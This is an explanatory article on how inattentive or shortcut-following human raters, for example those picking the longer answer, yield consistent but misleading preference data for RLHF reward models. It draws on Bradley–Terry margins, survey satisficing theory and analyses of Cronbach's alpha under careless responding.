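# How tired or inattentive raters produce consistent but misleading preference data

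## How pairwise choices become reward scores

Developers of AI chat assistants pay people, called raters, to compare two candidate answers to a request and pick the better one. They use many of these choices to build a reward model, a program that gives any answer a numerical score, and then train the assistant to produce answers that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It depends on raters weighing the answers, but raters get tired and bored, and some fall back on a shortcut such as "choose the longer one." Survey researchers call the underlying habit of settling for a good-enough answer satisficing.

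Suppose two raters compare the same pairs of answers, and in each pair the longer answer is slightly better on balance. The first rater reads both answers carefully, is often torn, and chooses the longer one 60 times in 100. The second glances at them and picks whichever looks longer, which, with a few slips, means choosing the longer one 95 times in 100. Under the standard method, the second rater's preference appears about seven times as strong as the first's.

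### From comparisons to a trained assistant

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. The developer first trains a language model that can follow requests. Raters then compare answers, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. Finally, an optimization algorithm samples new answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The raters' choices affect the language model only through these scores.

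Developers often ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer as well as which one they prefer. A common scale has five options, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and some early work used eight options with no tie. Most developers then discard the strength ratings and keep only which answer won. Meta was an exception with Llama 2, training the reward model to give a wider score gap where raters had stated a stronger preference. It dropped this for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. So when a reward model's score gaps vary between pairs, the differences usually come from something other than the preference strength raters reported.

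Much of the rating is paid professional work. Lambert describes vendors who deliver comparisons in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a smaller contract. One of the open questions he lists for the field is how repetitive labeling shifts a person's preferences. AI models now supply many comparisons too, though leading labs still treat human comparisons as a competitive asset.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

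To get from choices to scores, the developer needs a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves for ranking sports teams:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(scale × (score A − score B))

P is the probability that a rater picks A, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When the two scores are equal, P is 0.5. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. The scale sets how sharply P responds to that difference, and a high scale means there is little noise in the rater's choices.

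Reward-model training ordinarily fixes the scale at 1. The formula then also runs backwards, from the share p of choices that went to A to the difference in scores, which is the reward margin:

margin = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Share choosing A | Odds | Reward margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 0.95 | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |

The careful rater's choices imply a margin of 0.41, and the length-follower's imply a margin of 2.94. The margin grows fastest as choices approach certainty. Raising the rate at which a rater picks one response from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, while raising it from 95% to 99% adds 1.65. A rater who chose the same way every time would have no finite margin.

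Training minimizes the reward model's average penalty, which for each comparison is −ln(the probability the model gave to the rater's choice). For a group of similar comparisons in which raters chose A a share p of the time, the slope of the average penalty with respect to the margin is sigmoid(margin) − p. The fit settles where this slope is zero, which is where the predicted probability of A equals the observed share.

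However, nobody observes p for a single pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) contrast two uses of the formula in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. On Chatbot Arena, a public site, visitors compared 130 models in more than 1.7 million votes, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. In reward modeling, a given answer is typically compared with only one other, once. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that such one-off labels could in principle push the margins toward infinity. They say the main thing preventing this is the smoothness of neural networks. The networks give similar scores to similar answers, so choices on similar pairs also affect the margin on any one pair.

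This probably matters a good deal for shortcuts (a fairly direct inference). A cue such as length is present in every pair and easy to extract from the text. If many choices follow that cue, the network can easily use it to pool them.

### Strong preference or low noise

A rater who chooses one option over another 95% of the time may see a large difference in value and judge with ordinary noise, or may see a small difference and judge with almost no noise. The choice probability depends only on the product of the score difference and the scale, so a difference of 2.94 with a scale of 1 gives the same probability as a difference of 1 with a scale of 2.94.

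Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, explicitly model the noise in a rater's choice. Each answer has some value to the rater, a random error shifts that value at the moment of judging, and the rater picks whichever answer comes out higher. If τ is the spread of the errors, the probability of choosing A is sigmoid((value A − value B)/τ), so the difference in value is scaled by 1/τ. They then set τ to 1 "for simplicity", as nearly everyone does. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) states that multiplying the reward weights and the noise by the same constant leaves every choice probability unchanged. A scale of 1 is therefore a convention about units rather than a measured value.

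If every rater had the same scale on every pair, all margins would stretch or shrink together and the ranking of answers would stay the same. When the scale varies, the ranking can change. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, works through a case with three answers, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. Raters lean toward the better answer in every pair, but they find B against C easy to judge, so the log-odds there are five times as large as in the other two pairs. The fitted scores put B above A, because the fit treats the easy comparison as a big difference in value and raises B's score.

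Xing's model also includes a default, which is a preference unrelated to the difference in quality. If the default is steady, such as a taste for familiar formats or concise answers, Bradley–Terry scores can represent it exactly. The fitted score is then the true value times the scale, plus a bonus for the preferred feature. The fit looks perfect, so it would not alert a developer to the problem.

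A better statistical method could not separate raters' preferences from noise using their choices alone. *Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021), an economics paper, explains that preferences cannot be inferred from noisy choices without assumptions about how the noise is distributed. It also shows that response times can replace those assumptions under certain conditions, but this requires data beyond the choices themselves.

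Xing's reanalysis of a perception experiment shows that people can't be assumed to share a common scale. In the experiment, 25 participants made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars lay closer to a target angle. The experimenter set the angles, so the true gap was known. The slope linking gap to choice ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants. Without a bias toward either side, a one-step gap would produce the right choice about 61% of the time at the lowest slope and about 94% at the highest. This spread, from an identical gap, is close to that between the two raters at the start. The sixfold range shouldn't be applied to essay ratings, because judging bars is very different from judging essays and the slope reflects both eyesight and effort.

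### The assumption under test

Reward margins show strength of preference only if steadier choices mean stronger preferences. This assumption is reasonable for one person whose effort stays constant. In the bar experiment, participants chose more reliably as the gap grew.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studied whether people like AI answers that draw on personal information about them, provides a small direct check of this assumption. It reports that ten participants came back after three days to judge the same pairs again and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 repeats (68%). The rate was 74% (34 of 46) where they had first said "much better" and 59% (17 of 29) where they had said "slightly better". The assumption predicts a difference in this direction, but the support is weak. The 15-point gap has a standard error of about 11 points even if the repeats are treated as independent,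 and they came from only ten people. The participants were also judging answers to their own questions, so they had some reason to care.

Between people, and between kinds of difference, the assumption is much shakier. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with no inattention in it at all. One answer differs from its rival only by lacking an obvious spelling mistake. Another gives sound health information where its rival gives dangerous advice. Nearly everyone picks the better answer both times, so the formula assigns both improvements about the same margin. They collected over 25,000 judgments of how much raters would pay for an improvement, and a model trained on those amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices. (The test used the same kind of data as the winning method, which tilts it somewhat.)

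The size of the margin between reward scores matters when training a language model, but not when picking the best of several answers to one request. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, since the aim is to find the good one, and for picking an answer that's correct. In training, however, one set of weights has to serve all requests, and a change that improves some answers can make others worse. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a training run of a closely related method and found 27% of them worse off at the end than at the start, while the average improved. When the training objective adds up rewards across requests, a margin seven times as large counts seven times as much in determining which requests gain at the expense of others.

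Sun and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that each rater has a personal bias toward or against each answer, and that the difference between the two biases behaves like a fresh random draw for every pair. For the formula to hold, these draws must not systematically favor either side. A rater who uses length as a shortcut violates this assumption, because their bias favors the longer answer every time.

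### Consistency and validity

Consistency is how reliably a person's choices repeat or follow one pattern. The word covers several measurements that can come apart.

Repeat consistency means making the same choice when the same pair comes back. If a rater picks a given response with probability p, independently each time, the chance of a match is p² + (1 − p)². A careful rater who picks one response 60% of the time will match 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from random choice, while a rater who picks the longer response 95% of the time will match about 90% of the time.

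Order-swap consistency means choosing the same answer when the two answers trade places on the screen. A rater who always clicks the left-hand answer fails every swap, despite scoring perfectly on plain repeats. A rater who always picks the longer answer passes, because swapping doesn't change which answer is longer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), in which people rated how similar two answers were, tested repetition and order together by showing pairs again after a delay with the order reversed, and found the ratings highly stable. Combining the tests saves time, but a failure would not show whether the rater had judged inconsistently or been swayed by the order.

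Choices can also be consistent across different pairs, meaning that a single rule predicts them. Of the three kinds of consistency, ordinary training data contain only this one, because each pair appears once, with no repeats or swaps to examine. The reward model learns whatever pattern runs through the whole set.

Validity is the degree to which answers reflect what they are meant to measure. For preference data, Xing gives a usable target: the evaluation the developer wants a person to make after taking in everything relevant. A rater can score high on all three kinds of consistency but low on validity. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a rater may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong, and may do so every time.

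*LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising inside AI answers, repeatedly split its human judgments into random halves and found close agreement between them, at 0.975 and 0.966 in its two conditions. According to its documentation, this shows that the aggregate signal is reproducible. The halves would also match if every rater chose the longer answer, so high agreement doesn't show that raters judged the answers carefully.

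Agreement between raters doesn't show that they are right either, and it may be higher on surface features than on substance. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, raters agreed far more about whether two answers were similar in form (0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than about whether they were similar in meaning (0.33), and form is quicker to see. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) compared judges on 150 pairs of research proposals. Two AI judges gave exactly the same verdict 82% of the time, two people 44%, and an AI judge and a person about 64%. Many of the mismatches involved ties rather than opposite choices. Ranking judges by agreement alone would put the AI pair first, but it wouldn't show whether either AI judge had picked the better proposal.

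A preference for long answers isn't necessarily a mistake. A rater who wants thoroughness and reads every word might pick the longer answer nearly every time because it covers more. That rater and one who only glances at the answers can make identical choices as long as the extra length is useful, but their choices differ when it is padding.

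## Why low effort often produces a rule instead of random answers

Survey research suggests that people who save effort often answer by a rule instead of at random. If raters who stop weighing answers do the same, the rule can push many of their choices in the same direction. Random choices would do fairly limited damage, because they pull the share for each answer toward 50%, which shrinks the reward margins but leaves the better answer ahead on average.

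### From Simon to survey research

The idea of satisficing comes from the economist Herbert Simon. Economists in the 1950s usually modeled people as knowing all their options, placing every outcome on a single scale, and picking the highest. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon saw no evidence that people do these computations when a choice has any complexity. He suggested that they might instead sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones. For example, a homeowner might decide to sell for $15,000 or more. The owner would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but may have to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. Looking only for a satisfactory outcome can also greatly reduce the computation. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ variations, but that a player looking only for a clearly won position could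 get by with examining fewer than 100.

In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon described satisficing as forming an aspiration level (a standard for what is good enough), searching, and taking the first option that meets it. The level rises where good options are plentiful and falls where they are scarce. A rater who reads answer A, finds it good enough and picks it without properly reading B is satisficing.

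Choosing the longer answer is closer to replacing an abstract goal with an observable and measurable one than to stopping at the first acceptable option. Simon lists these as separate procedures in the lecture. He had come across goal replacement in Milwaukee in 1934–35, where two agencies jointly managed the city's playgrounds. Their heads agreed on the aims of the program but kept fighting over how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. Nobody could measure what an extra dollar for either one achieved, so each official fell back on a narrower goal. One saw a playground as a green space to look after, and the other saw it as a place for children to play with adult guidance. A rater likewise has trouble measuring which answer is better but can see at a glance which is longer.

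Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin brought satisficing into survey research in 1987, and Krosnick set out the full theory in 1991. Survey researchers use "satisficing" more broadly than Simon did, to mean giving any acceptable answer that takes less work than the best one. Choosing by length can also count as satisficing in this sense.

### What low effort does to the four steps of answering

*Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) divides answering an attitude question into four steps. The respondent works out what the question is about, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings, combines them into a judgment, and reports that judgment using the available options.

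Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, distinguishes weak from strong satisficing by what happens to these steps. A weak satisficer carries out all four, but less carefully. A strong satisficer reads the question superficially, skips retrieval and judgment altogether, and gives an answer that will look reasonable to the researcher. Krosnick treats full effort and strong satisficing as the two ends of a continuum. The steps carry over fairly naturally to a rater comparing two AI answers:

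| Step | Full effort | Weak satisficing | Strong satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | Work out what the user needed | Skim the request | Glance at the request |
| Retrieve | Read both answers and recall or look up the facts needed to check them | Read one answer and skim the other | Skip |
| Judge | Weigh accuracy, coverage and clarity | Settle on the first reason that favors either answer | Skip |
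| Report | Pick the answer that matches the judgment | Pick roughly | Pick by a cue |

Answer quality still has some influence on a weak satisficer's choices, but it doesn't directly affect a strong satisficer's choices. Any regularity in the strong satisficer's choices therefore has to come from something else, such as a cue.

### When people satisfice

Krosnick's theory has three factors: satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder, and less likely as the respondent's ability and motivation rise. Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues (2019), in *Satisficing in Surveys*, give his 1991 version as a formula:

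P(satisficing) = (a₁ × difficulty) / (a₂ × ability × a₃ × motivation)

The a's are weights. The result can exceed 1, so the formula works better as an index than as a literal probability. It predicts that the factors multiply each other's effects. If all the weights and the ability are 1, doubling the difficulty from 1 to 2 raises the index from 0.5 to 1 for a rater with motivation 2, but from 1 to 2 for a rater with motivation 1. Hard comparisons should therefore do the most harm among the least motivated raters.

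The evidence for the three factors is uneven. Ability has decent support. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, used a 1980 American survey in which respondents rated the importance of thirteen qualities in a child, such as honesty and good manners. People with more education varied their ratings more (a correlation of 0.25). For difficulty, Krosnick cites a 1927 experiment in which the order of the options affected answers more as questions got harder and respondents got tired.

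The role of motivation is less clear. Krosnick and Alwin expected parents to answer questions about children more carefully than non-parents, and found no difference. However, *Personality and survey satisficing* (Sturgis and Brunton-Smith, 2023) treats conscientiousness and agreeableness as part of motivation, and found that these traits had large effects on how often people gave middle answers, straightlined or said "don't know". Perhaps effort depends more on personality than on interest in the topic.

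Low-effort answering, or satisficing, may also be fairly stable over time. *Satisficing Response Behavior Across Time* (Kraemer, Silber and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with six rounds of questions in a German online panel. Satisficing occurred in every round, but its extent did not change from round to round, regardless of respondents' ability or motivation. The rounds were one month or about three months apart and mostly took around 15 minutes, so the result is weak evidence about how a rater behaves in the sixth hour of a shift.

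All three factors seem unfavorable when people rate AI answers, though this is an inference from surveys. The answers can be long and technical, the rater may not know the subject, and the result will affect someone other than the rater.

### Most of the strategies leave a pattern

Krosnick's theory includes six ways to produce an acceptable answer with little effort. The table below follows Roberts and colleagues in sorting them into weak and strong forms, and its last column adds the effect of each one on the data.

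| Strategy | Form | What it leaves in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the first acceptable option | Weak | A pattern: options in certain positions gain |
| Agreeing with whatever the question asserts | Weak | A pattern: "agree" gains |
| Endorsing the status quo | Strong | A pattern: "keep things the same" gains |
| Not differentiating between items | Strong | A pattern: one point on the scale repeats |
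| Saying "don't know" | Strong | A pattern: non-answers pile up |
| Choosing at random ("mental coin-flipping") | Strong | Noise |

Only the last of these is random responding. "Choose the longer answer" isn't on the list, presumably because survey options tend to be short and similar in length. But the rule still fits Krosnick's description of strong satisficing, since the person takes a cue from the wording instead of making a judgment.

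Order effects are good evidence that low effort favors certain options. If it only added randomness, the options would drift toward equal shares regardless of their order. In Krosnick's review of questions with a list of distinct options, all the order effects found in studies that showed the options visually favored the early ones. When interviewers read the options aloud, nearly all the effects favored the late ones. Krosnick argues that low effort contributes to both patterns. In his explanation, people reading a list start at the top, easily find a reason for whatever they consider first, and then tire or stop, while people listening to a list can think longest about the option they heard last. Limited memory also contributes to the effect for spoken lists, so effort isn't the only cause.

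In one experiment, researchers gave people the choices "agree" and "disagree" without any questions, and told them to guess which answers the experimenter had in mind. Even with no content to respond to, people guessed "agree" much more often than "disagree".

With real questions, the tendency to agree leads people to contradict themselves. Someone who agrees with "I enjoy socializing" should disagree with "I don't enjoy socializing", so answers to such pairs should have a strong negative correlation. Krosnick reports an average correlation of only −0.22 across more than 40 studies. In ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, while only 42% disagreed with its opposite.

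Raters who don't differentiate between items could still be answering randomly, if each picked an arbitrary point on the scale and stuck to it. Krosnick and Alwin note that this would weaken the correlations between the ratings and other variables, whereas a systematic choice of point could strengthen them, weaken them or leave them unchanged. They expected satisficers to rate all thirteen qualities as highly important, since all are desirable. Almost 10% of respondents gave every quality the same rating. Less educated respondents, who varied their ratings less, also gave higher ratings on average (the correlation between education and average rating was −0.16). That fits a systematic choice, though the correlation is small.

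### Why a rule is cheaper than a coin flip

In Krosnick's account, a strong satisficer looks for a cue that points to an answer that is easy to select and, if necessary, to defend, and chooses arbitrarily only when there is no such cue. Two AI answers nearly always differ in some visible way, such as length, headings or tone, so a rater will rarely need to choose arbitrarily.

Following a cue also saves raters from making a new decision on every pair. Once they have settled on picking the longer response, they only need to see which one is longer, whereas choosing at random without a coin means making up their mind each time with nothing to go on. This is reasoning rather than measurement, but it fits the theory's emphasis on saving mental work.

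Always clicking the left-hand answer is also a rule, and it would take even less effort. Its effect on a reward model depends on whether the software shuffles the two answers. If it does, the left-hand answer is sometimes the longer one and sometimes the shorter one, so the choices look random with respect to everything in the reward model's input. A preference for length persists whether the answers are shuffled or swapped, so the rules that cause trouble are those based on a property of the text itself.

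Some projects ask raters to explain their choices, so it helps raters to choose in a way they can defend. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes how this worked for *Community Alignment*, a dataset of human preferences among AI answers. The project asked for a written justification of every choice during training and of 28% of choices in the main collection, and it removed raters who repeatedly gave poor justifications. A rater who picks the longer answer can write "It's more detailed and covers more ground", which is a plausible reason, after only glancing at the answers. A rater who chooses at random would need a new reason each time, sometimes for an answer that is plainly worse. Asking for reasons therefore probably catches raters who choose at random more easily than those who choose by length, unless the person checking the reasons also reads the answers.

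Cues such as length are also easy to judge accurately. Two people can disagree about which of two explanations is clearer, and one person can change their mind, but it is usually clear which is longer. A rater who switches from judging merit to judging length therefore becomes more consistent, which appears in the Bradley–Terry model as either a larger difference in value or a higher scale.

### Three ways to choose between answers

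AI answers are hard to compare partly because they differ in several respects at once. Simon noted in 1955 that classical theory requires people to put oranges and apples on a single scale, which they may not be able to do. Psychologists have described several ways people choose between options with many features, and three are useful here.

Suppose a user asks why a spreadsheet formula returns an error. Answer A is long and friendly and covers five possible causes under neat headings, but the fix it recommends doesn't work. Answer B is three blunt sentences with a fix that does. A rater might score them from 1 to 3 on each feature, and give each feature a weight for its importance:

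| Feature | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Coverage | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Layout | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Tone | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A rater who weighs everything multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. A gets 5 + 6 + 3 + 3 = 17 and B gets 15 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 21, so the rater picks B.

A rater who counts advantages ignores how much each one matters and how large each difference is. If response A is ahead on coverage, layout and tone, and response B is ahead only on accuracy, the rater picks A, three advantages to one.

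A rater using "take the best" compares features in order of importance and chooses based on the first one that differs. Accuracy comes first and B is more accurate, so the rater picks B and ignores the other features. If A and B had been equally accurate, the rater would have moved on to coverage and picked A.

In this example, the rule that used one feature agreed with the full weighing, while the rule that used all four did not, so relying on a single feature is not in itself a sign of carelessness. To apply "take the best" here, the rater still has to find out which fix works, which is the most laborious part of the comparison.

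A rater who picks by length can be seen as using "take the best", but checking features in order of how easy they are to see instead of how important they are. That rater picks A within a second or two, and might compare headings if the lengths were equal.

The strategies also respond differently when the answers change. Suppose someone partly corrects A's advice, raising its accuracy score from 1 to 2. A's total is now 22 to B's 21, so the rater who weighs everything switches to A. The rater who decides on accuracy stays with B. The rater who goes by length stays with A, and would do so no matter how accurate or dangerous its advice was.

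### Telling a shortcut from a preference

A rater forms a preference by evaluating the answers, and a shortcut replaces that evaluation. Both can lead to the same choice, so the choice alone often doesn't reveal how the rater reached it. Krosnick and Alwin faced the same difficulty with ratings of thirteen qualities in children. They accepted that a respondent's ratings may vary little partly because the respondent really does value the qualities about equally.

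A rater who reads every word and picks the longer answer because they want thoroughness isn't satisficing, however often they do it. They have gone through all four steps, so their choices are evidence of what a person wants after taking in the answers. Developers might prefer raters with different tastes, but that is a matter of recruitment rather than effort.

A rater who picks the longer answer without reading either is a strong satisficer. This is true even when the longer answer is better, because the rater would have picked it even if it were worse.

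It is harder to classify a rater who relies on length because they have learned from experience that longer answers are usually better. If they no longer read the answers, they skip the same steps as the rater who never made the effort, so they are also satisficing by Krosnick's definition. Unlike that rater, they have some grounds for their rule.

Many raters probably use a rule only when they can't decide. They read both answers and, if neither seems better, pick the longer one to finish sooner. Their choices reflect real judgment when there is a clear winner, but on close pairs they consistently favor the longer answer, so a near-tie can look like a strong preference. This is weak satisficing if the rater could have found a difference with more work. If the answers are equally good, the honest response would be a tie.

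*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) classifies satisficing as a measurement artifact, which carries no information about preferences. It separates this from preferences that people construct on the spot from salient features, which carry weak information. A rater with no settled view about two explanations of tax law might well construct one based on their length. The paper also has a category for people with no real preference at all, and one sign of this is that their answers change when they see the same question again. This test would miss a rater who chooses by length, because that rater's answers hardly change.

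### When a simple rule makes sense

Simon did not regard satisficing as a defect. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, quote his remark that "bounded rationality is not irrationality", and argue that whether a simple rule is rational depends on the setting. When people know all the possible outcomes and their probabilities, satisficing typically does worse than calculating the best option. When people can't list the outcomes in advance, or the calculation is too big to carry out, a simple rule can beat a complex one. Artinger and colleagues want researchers to find out which rules work in a given setting by testing them against each other on new cases.

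Judging an AI answer is mostly the second kind of problem, since nobody can list everything a user might do with a piece of advice. So a rater who relies on length isn't necessarily foolish. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70 of 100 pairs, and a careful reader would identify the better answer in 80. Reading takes several minutes per pair, while checking the length takes a few seconds. Someone who just wanted a decent answer for their own use could reasonably decide that ten more good choices weren't worth hours of reading.

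The developer, by contrast, wants to find out what people think of the answers after considering them, so the kind of error matters as well as the number. The careful reader's 20 mistakes might fall on many kinds of pairs, and other careful readers would make different mistakes, so collecting more opinions would help. The length-follower's 30 mistakes are exactly the 30 pairs in which the shorter answer was better. Ten more raters with the same rule would get the same 30 pairs wrong, and the developer could have produced all of their labels for free by counting words.

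## How careless answers raise reliability in questionnaires

Careless answers can make a questionnaire look more reliable than it is. Survey researchers long treated them as random error, which makes answers less consistent and weakens the links between questions. Some careless answers do have this effect, and the mathematics of the usual reliability measure shows when to expect each result.

### Cronbach's alpha

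Psychologists seldom measure a trait with a single question. A scale for anxiety might have seven questions, or items, about different symptoms, and a person's score is the sum of the answers. Cronbach's alpha measures how well the items agree, meaning whether people who answer high on one also tend to answer high on the others. Carden, Camper and Holtzman (2019), in *Cronbach’s Alpha Under Insufficient Effort Responding*, use this form:

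alpha = k × c / ((k − 1) × c + v)

Here k is the number of items. The average variance, v, measures how much people's answers to an item differ. The average covariance, c, measures how much the answers to two different items rise and fall together. If answers to different items are unrelated, c and alpha are both 0. If people differ from each other but each gives the same answer to every item, c equals v and alpha is 1. A five-item scale with v = 2 and c = 1 has an alpha of 5/6, or 0.83.

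Many researchers use alpha as their only measure of reliability. Carden and colleagues cite a count in which 109 of 118 studies in leading American psychology journals reported no other. A high alpha is reassuring if people read the questions, because their answers to items that measure the same thing should agree. But alpha depends only on how much the answers agree, so it comes out the same whatever causes the agreement.

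### Mixing careless answers with careful ones

Carden and colleagues assume that each respondent is either careful throughout or careless throughout, and that a share p of them are careless. Write v₁ and c₁ for the careful group's average variance and covariance, and v₂ and c₂ for the careless group's. The mixed sample then has

c = (1 − p)c₁ + p·c₂ + p(1 − p)G

v = (1 − p)v₁ + p·v₂ + p(1 − p)H

The gap on an item is the difference between the two groups' mean answers. G is the average product of the gaps on two different items, and H is the average squared gap. If the careless group's mean is two points higher on every item, G and H are both 4.

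The next step is to put these values into the formula for alpha and compare the result with the careful group's alpha. Carden and colleagues show that the difference has the same sign as ap² + bp, where

a = c₁H − v₁G

b = v₁c₂ − c₁v₂ − a

The meaning is easier to see after dividing by p, which is positive and so doesn't affect the sign, and rearranging:

(v₁c₂ − c₁v₂) + (1 − p)(v₁G − c₁H)

The first bracket compares agreement within the two groups. It is positive when the careless answers agree with each other more closely, relative to their variance, than the careful answers do. The second bracket depends on the gaps between the groups. When the gap is the same on every item, this bracket equals the squared gap times (v₁ − c₁), which can't be negative because an average covariance never exceeds the average variance. A uniform gap between careful and careless people therefore raises alpha,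 even if the careless answers are uncorrelated with each other.

The expression is linear in p, so it can change sign only once. Careless answers may therefore raise alpha at every careless share, lower it at every share, raise it at low shares and lower it at high ones, do the reverse, or leave it unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, careful people average 2 on a five-point scale and their answers agree moderately well, while careless people average 4 and their answers are unrelated. Alpha is too high until careless people make up 75% of the sample, and too low after that.

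This model leaves out the fact that people often start carefully and tire partway through. Carden and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that more realistic versions may need simulation because the algebra becomes unmanageable.

### Straightlining

A straightliner gives the same answer to every item, so among straightliners the covariance between items equals the item variance. With c₂ = v₂, the first bracket becomes v₂(v₁ − c₁), which is positive unless the careful answers agree perfectly. If the careful group has the same mean on every item and no item is reverse-worded, the second bracket can't be negative. Any number of straightliners then raises alpha.

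Reverse-worded items change how careless answers affect reliability. An anxiety scale might include "I usually feel calm", and researchers flip the scores on such items before adding them up. Someone who marks 5 all the way down then gets a 5 on some items and a 1 on others. In an example from Carden and colleagues, careless people's scores alternate between the two ends of the scale. With their numbers, alpha falls until the careless make up about 41% of the sample, then rises as their share grows further.

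Real data broadly fit this account. Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026), in *More than just noise*, gave 1,112 Turkish students a 36-item scale with six reverse-worded items. The questionnaire also had an extra item with the instruction to mark "Neutral", which 126 students failed to follow. Removing those students raised alpha, mainly in the two subscales that contained reverse-worded items, so carelessness had been lowering reliability in this sample. Carden and colleagues describe an earlier study of 30 personality scales in which carelessness also generally lowered alpha. The notable exception was a section with eight normally worded items and only two reversed ones, where carelessness raised alpha.

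### Random answers

When people answer at random, their answers to different items are unrelated, so c₂ is 0 and the first bracket is negative. If the careful and careless groups have the same mean on every item, the second bracket is 0, and alpha must fall if it was initially positive.

Alpha can rise when careful and careless respondents have different mean answers. Carden and colleagues illustrate this with simulated answers from ten people to five items. The six careful people average about 2 and the four careless people about 4, and within each group the answers are drawn independently. The estimated alpha is 0.13 for the careful group and 0.063 for the careless group, but 0.87 for all ten people together, which most researchers would consider good.

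The careful people's five answers add up to between 6 and 11, and the careless people's to between 17 and 21. Anyone who scores high on one item is probably careless, and so probably scores high on the other four as well. The items correlate only because the two groups score differently.

This example is deliberately artificial, since attentive people's answers to a real scale would normally be related. But a large gap between the means of attentive and random answers is realistic. On a questionnaire about psychopathy, most attentive people score near the bottom, while random answers average out near the middle. A gap is also likely on tests, because people who guess get fewer items right. *A clarification of the effects of rapid guessing on coefficient alpha* (2009) examined real data from tests with little at stake for those taking them. In those data, random answers raised the covariance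 of more item pairs than they lowered, which inflated the reliability estimates.

DeSimone, DeSimone and colleagues (2018), in *The Differential Impacts of Two Forms of Insufficient Effort Responding*, had earlier simulated straightlining and random answering, including by people who were careless for only part of a survey. Straightlining tended to raise the correlations between items and alpha, while random answering tended to lower both. They concluded that straightlining may have the larger effect in organizational research. The later algebra confirms their result for straightlining, but in it the effect of random answering depends on the group means.

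Most surveys probably contain both random responders and straightliners, so it matters which group affects reliability more. Carden and colleagues consider a five-item scale with an alpha of 0.40, where 20% of people answer randomly and 5% straightline. All groups have the same means and variances. They conclude that alpha falls, but they miscalculate 0.2 × 2 as 0.04. With the correct value of 0.4, alpha rises to about 0.44, even though random responders outnumber straightliners four to one.

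When means and variances are equal, careless respondents raise alpha if the straightliners' share of the careless group is larger than the average correlation between the careful group's items. They are therefore more likely to raise alpha on a weak scale than on a good one. In the corrected example, the share is 20% and the average correlation is about 0.12, so alpha rises. If the careful group's alpha had been 0.80, the average correlation would have been 0.44, and the same careless people would have lowered alpha to about 0.76.

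Wertheimer's master's thesis, *Identifying the Types of Insufficient Effort Responders* (2017), sorted the people in five existing datasets into conscientious, random and patterned responders. According to Carden and colleagues' summary, removing the random group tended to raise alpha and removing the patterned group tended to lower it. Removing both groups raised alpha slightly, so the random answers affected it somewhat more than the patterned ones in those datasets.

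The same arithmetic can be applied to raters who compare AI answers. In a hypothetical set of 50 pairs, the answers are so close that careful raters pick the longer one half the time, while the remaining one in five raters pick it 95% of the time. Each rater's choices are independent across pairs. If each pair is treated as an item, scored 1 when the rater picks the longer answer and 0 otherwise, alpha is 0 within each group because the choices are unrelated. Alpha for the mixed group is 0.89, because the choices reliably distinguish raters who follow length from those who don't.

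If all the raters chose by length, they would agree on most pairs, but alpha would drop back to 0 because it depends on stable differences between people, and none would be left. So a low alpha doesn't rule out a shared shortcut.

### Straightliners in a Norwegian survey

Skogen, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Straightlining prevalence across domains of social media use*, show how consistent such answers can look. They analyzed the LifeOnSoMe survey, in which 3,285 adolescents in Bergen responded to 64 successive statements about social media, each with five response options. They counted anyone who gave at least 16 identical answers in a row as a straightliner. The 177 straightliners made up 5.4% of the sample, and the rate was higher among boys (8.6%) than girls (2.9%).

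Six groups of statements formed scales, and Skogen and colleagues calculated alpha separately for the straightliners and for everyone else:

| Scale | Items | Alpha, everyone else | Alpha, straightliners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-presentation | 7 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Negative acts and exclusion | 5 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Unwanted attention | 3 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Subjective overuse | 5 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Social obligations | 8 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
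| Source of concern | 3 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

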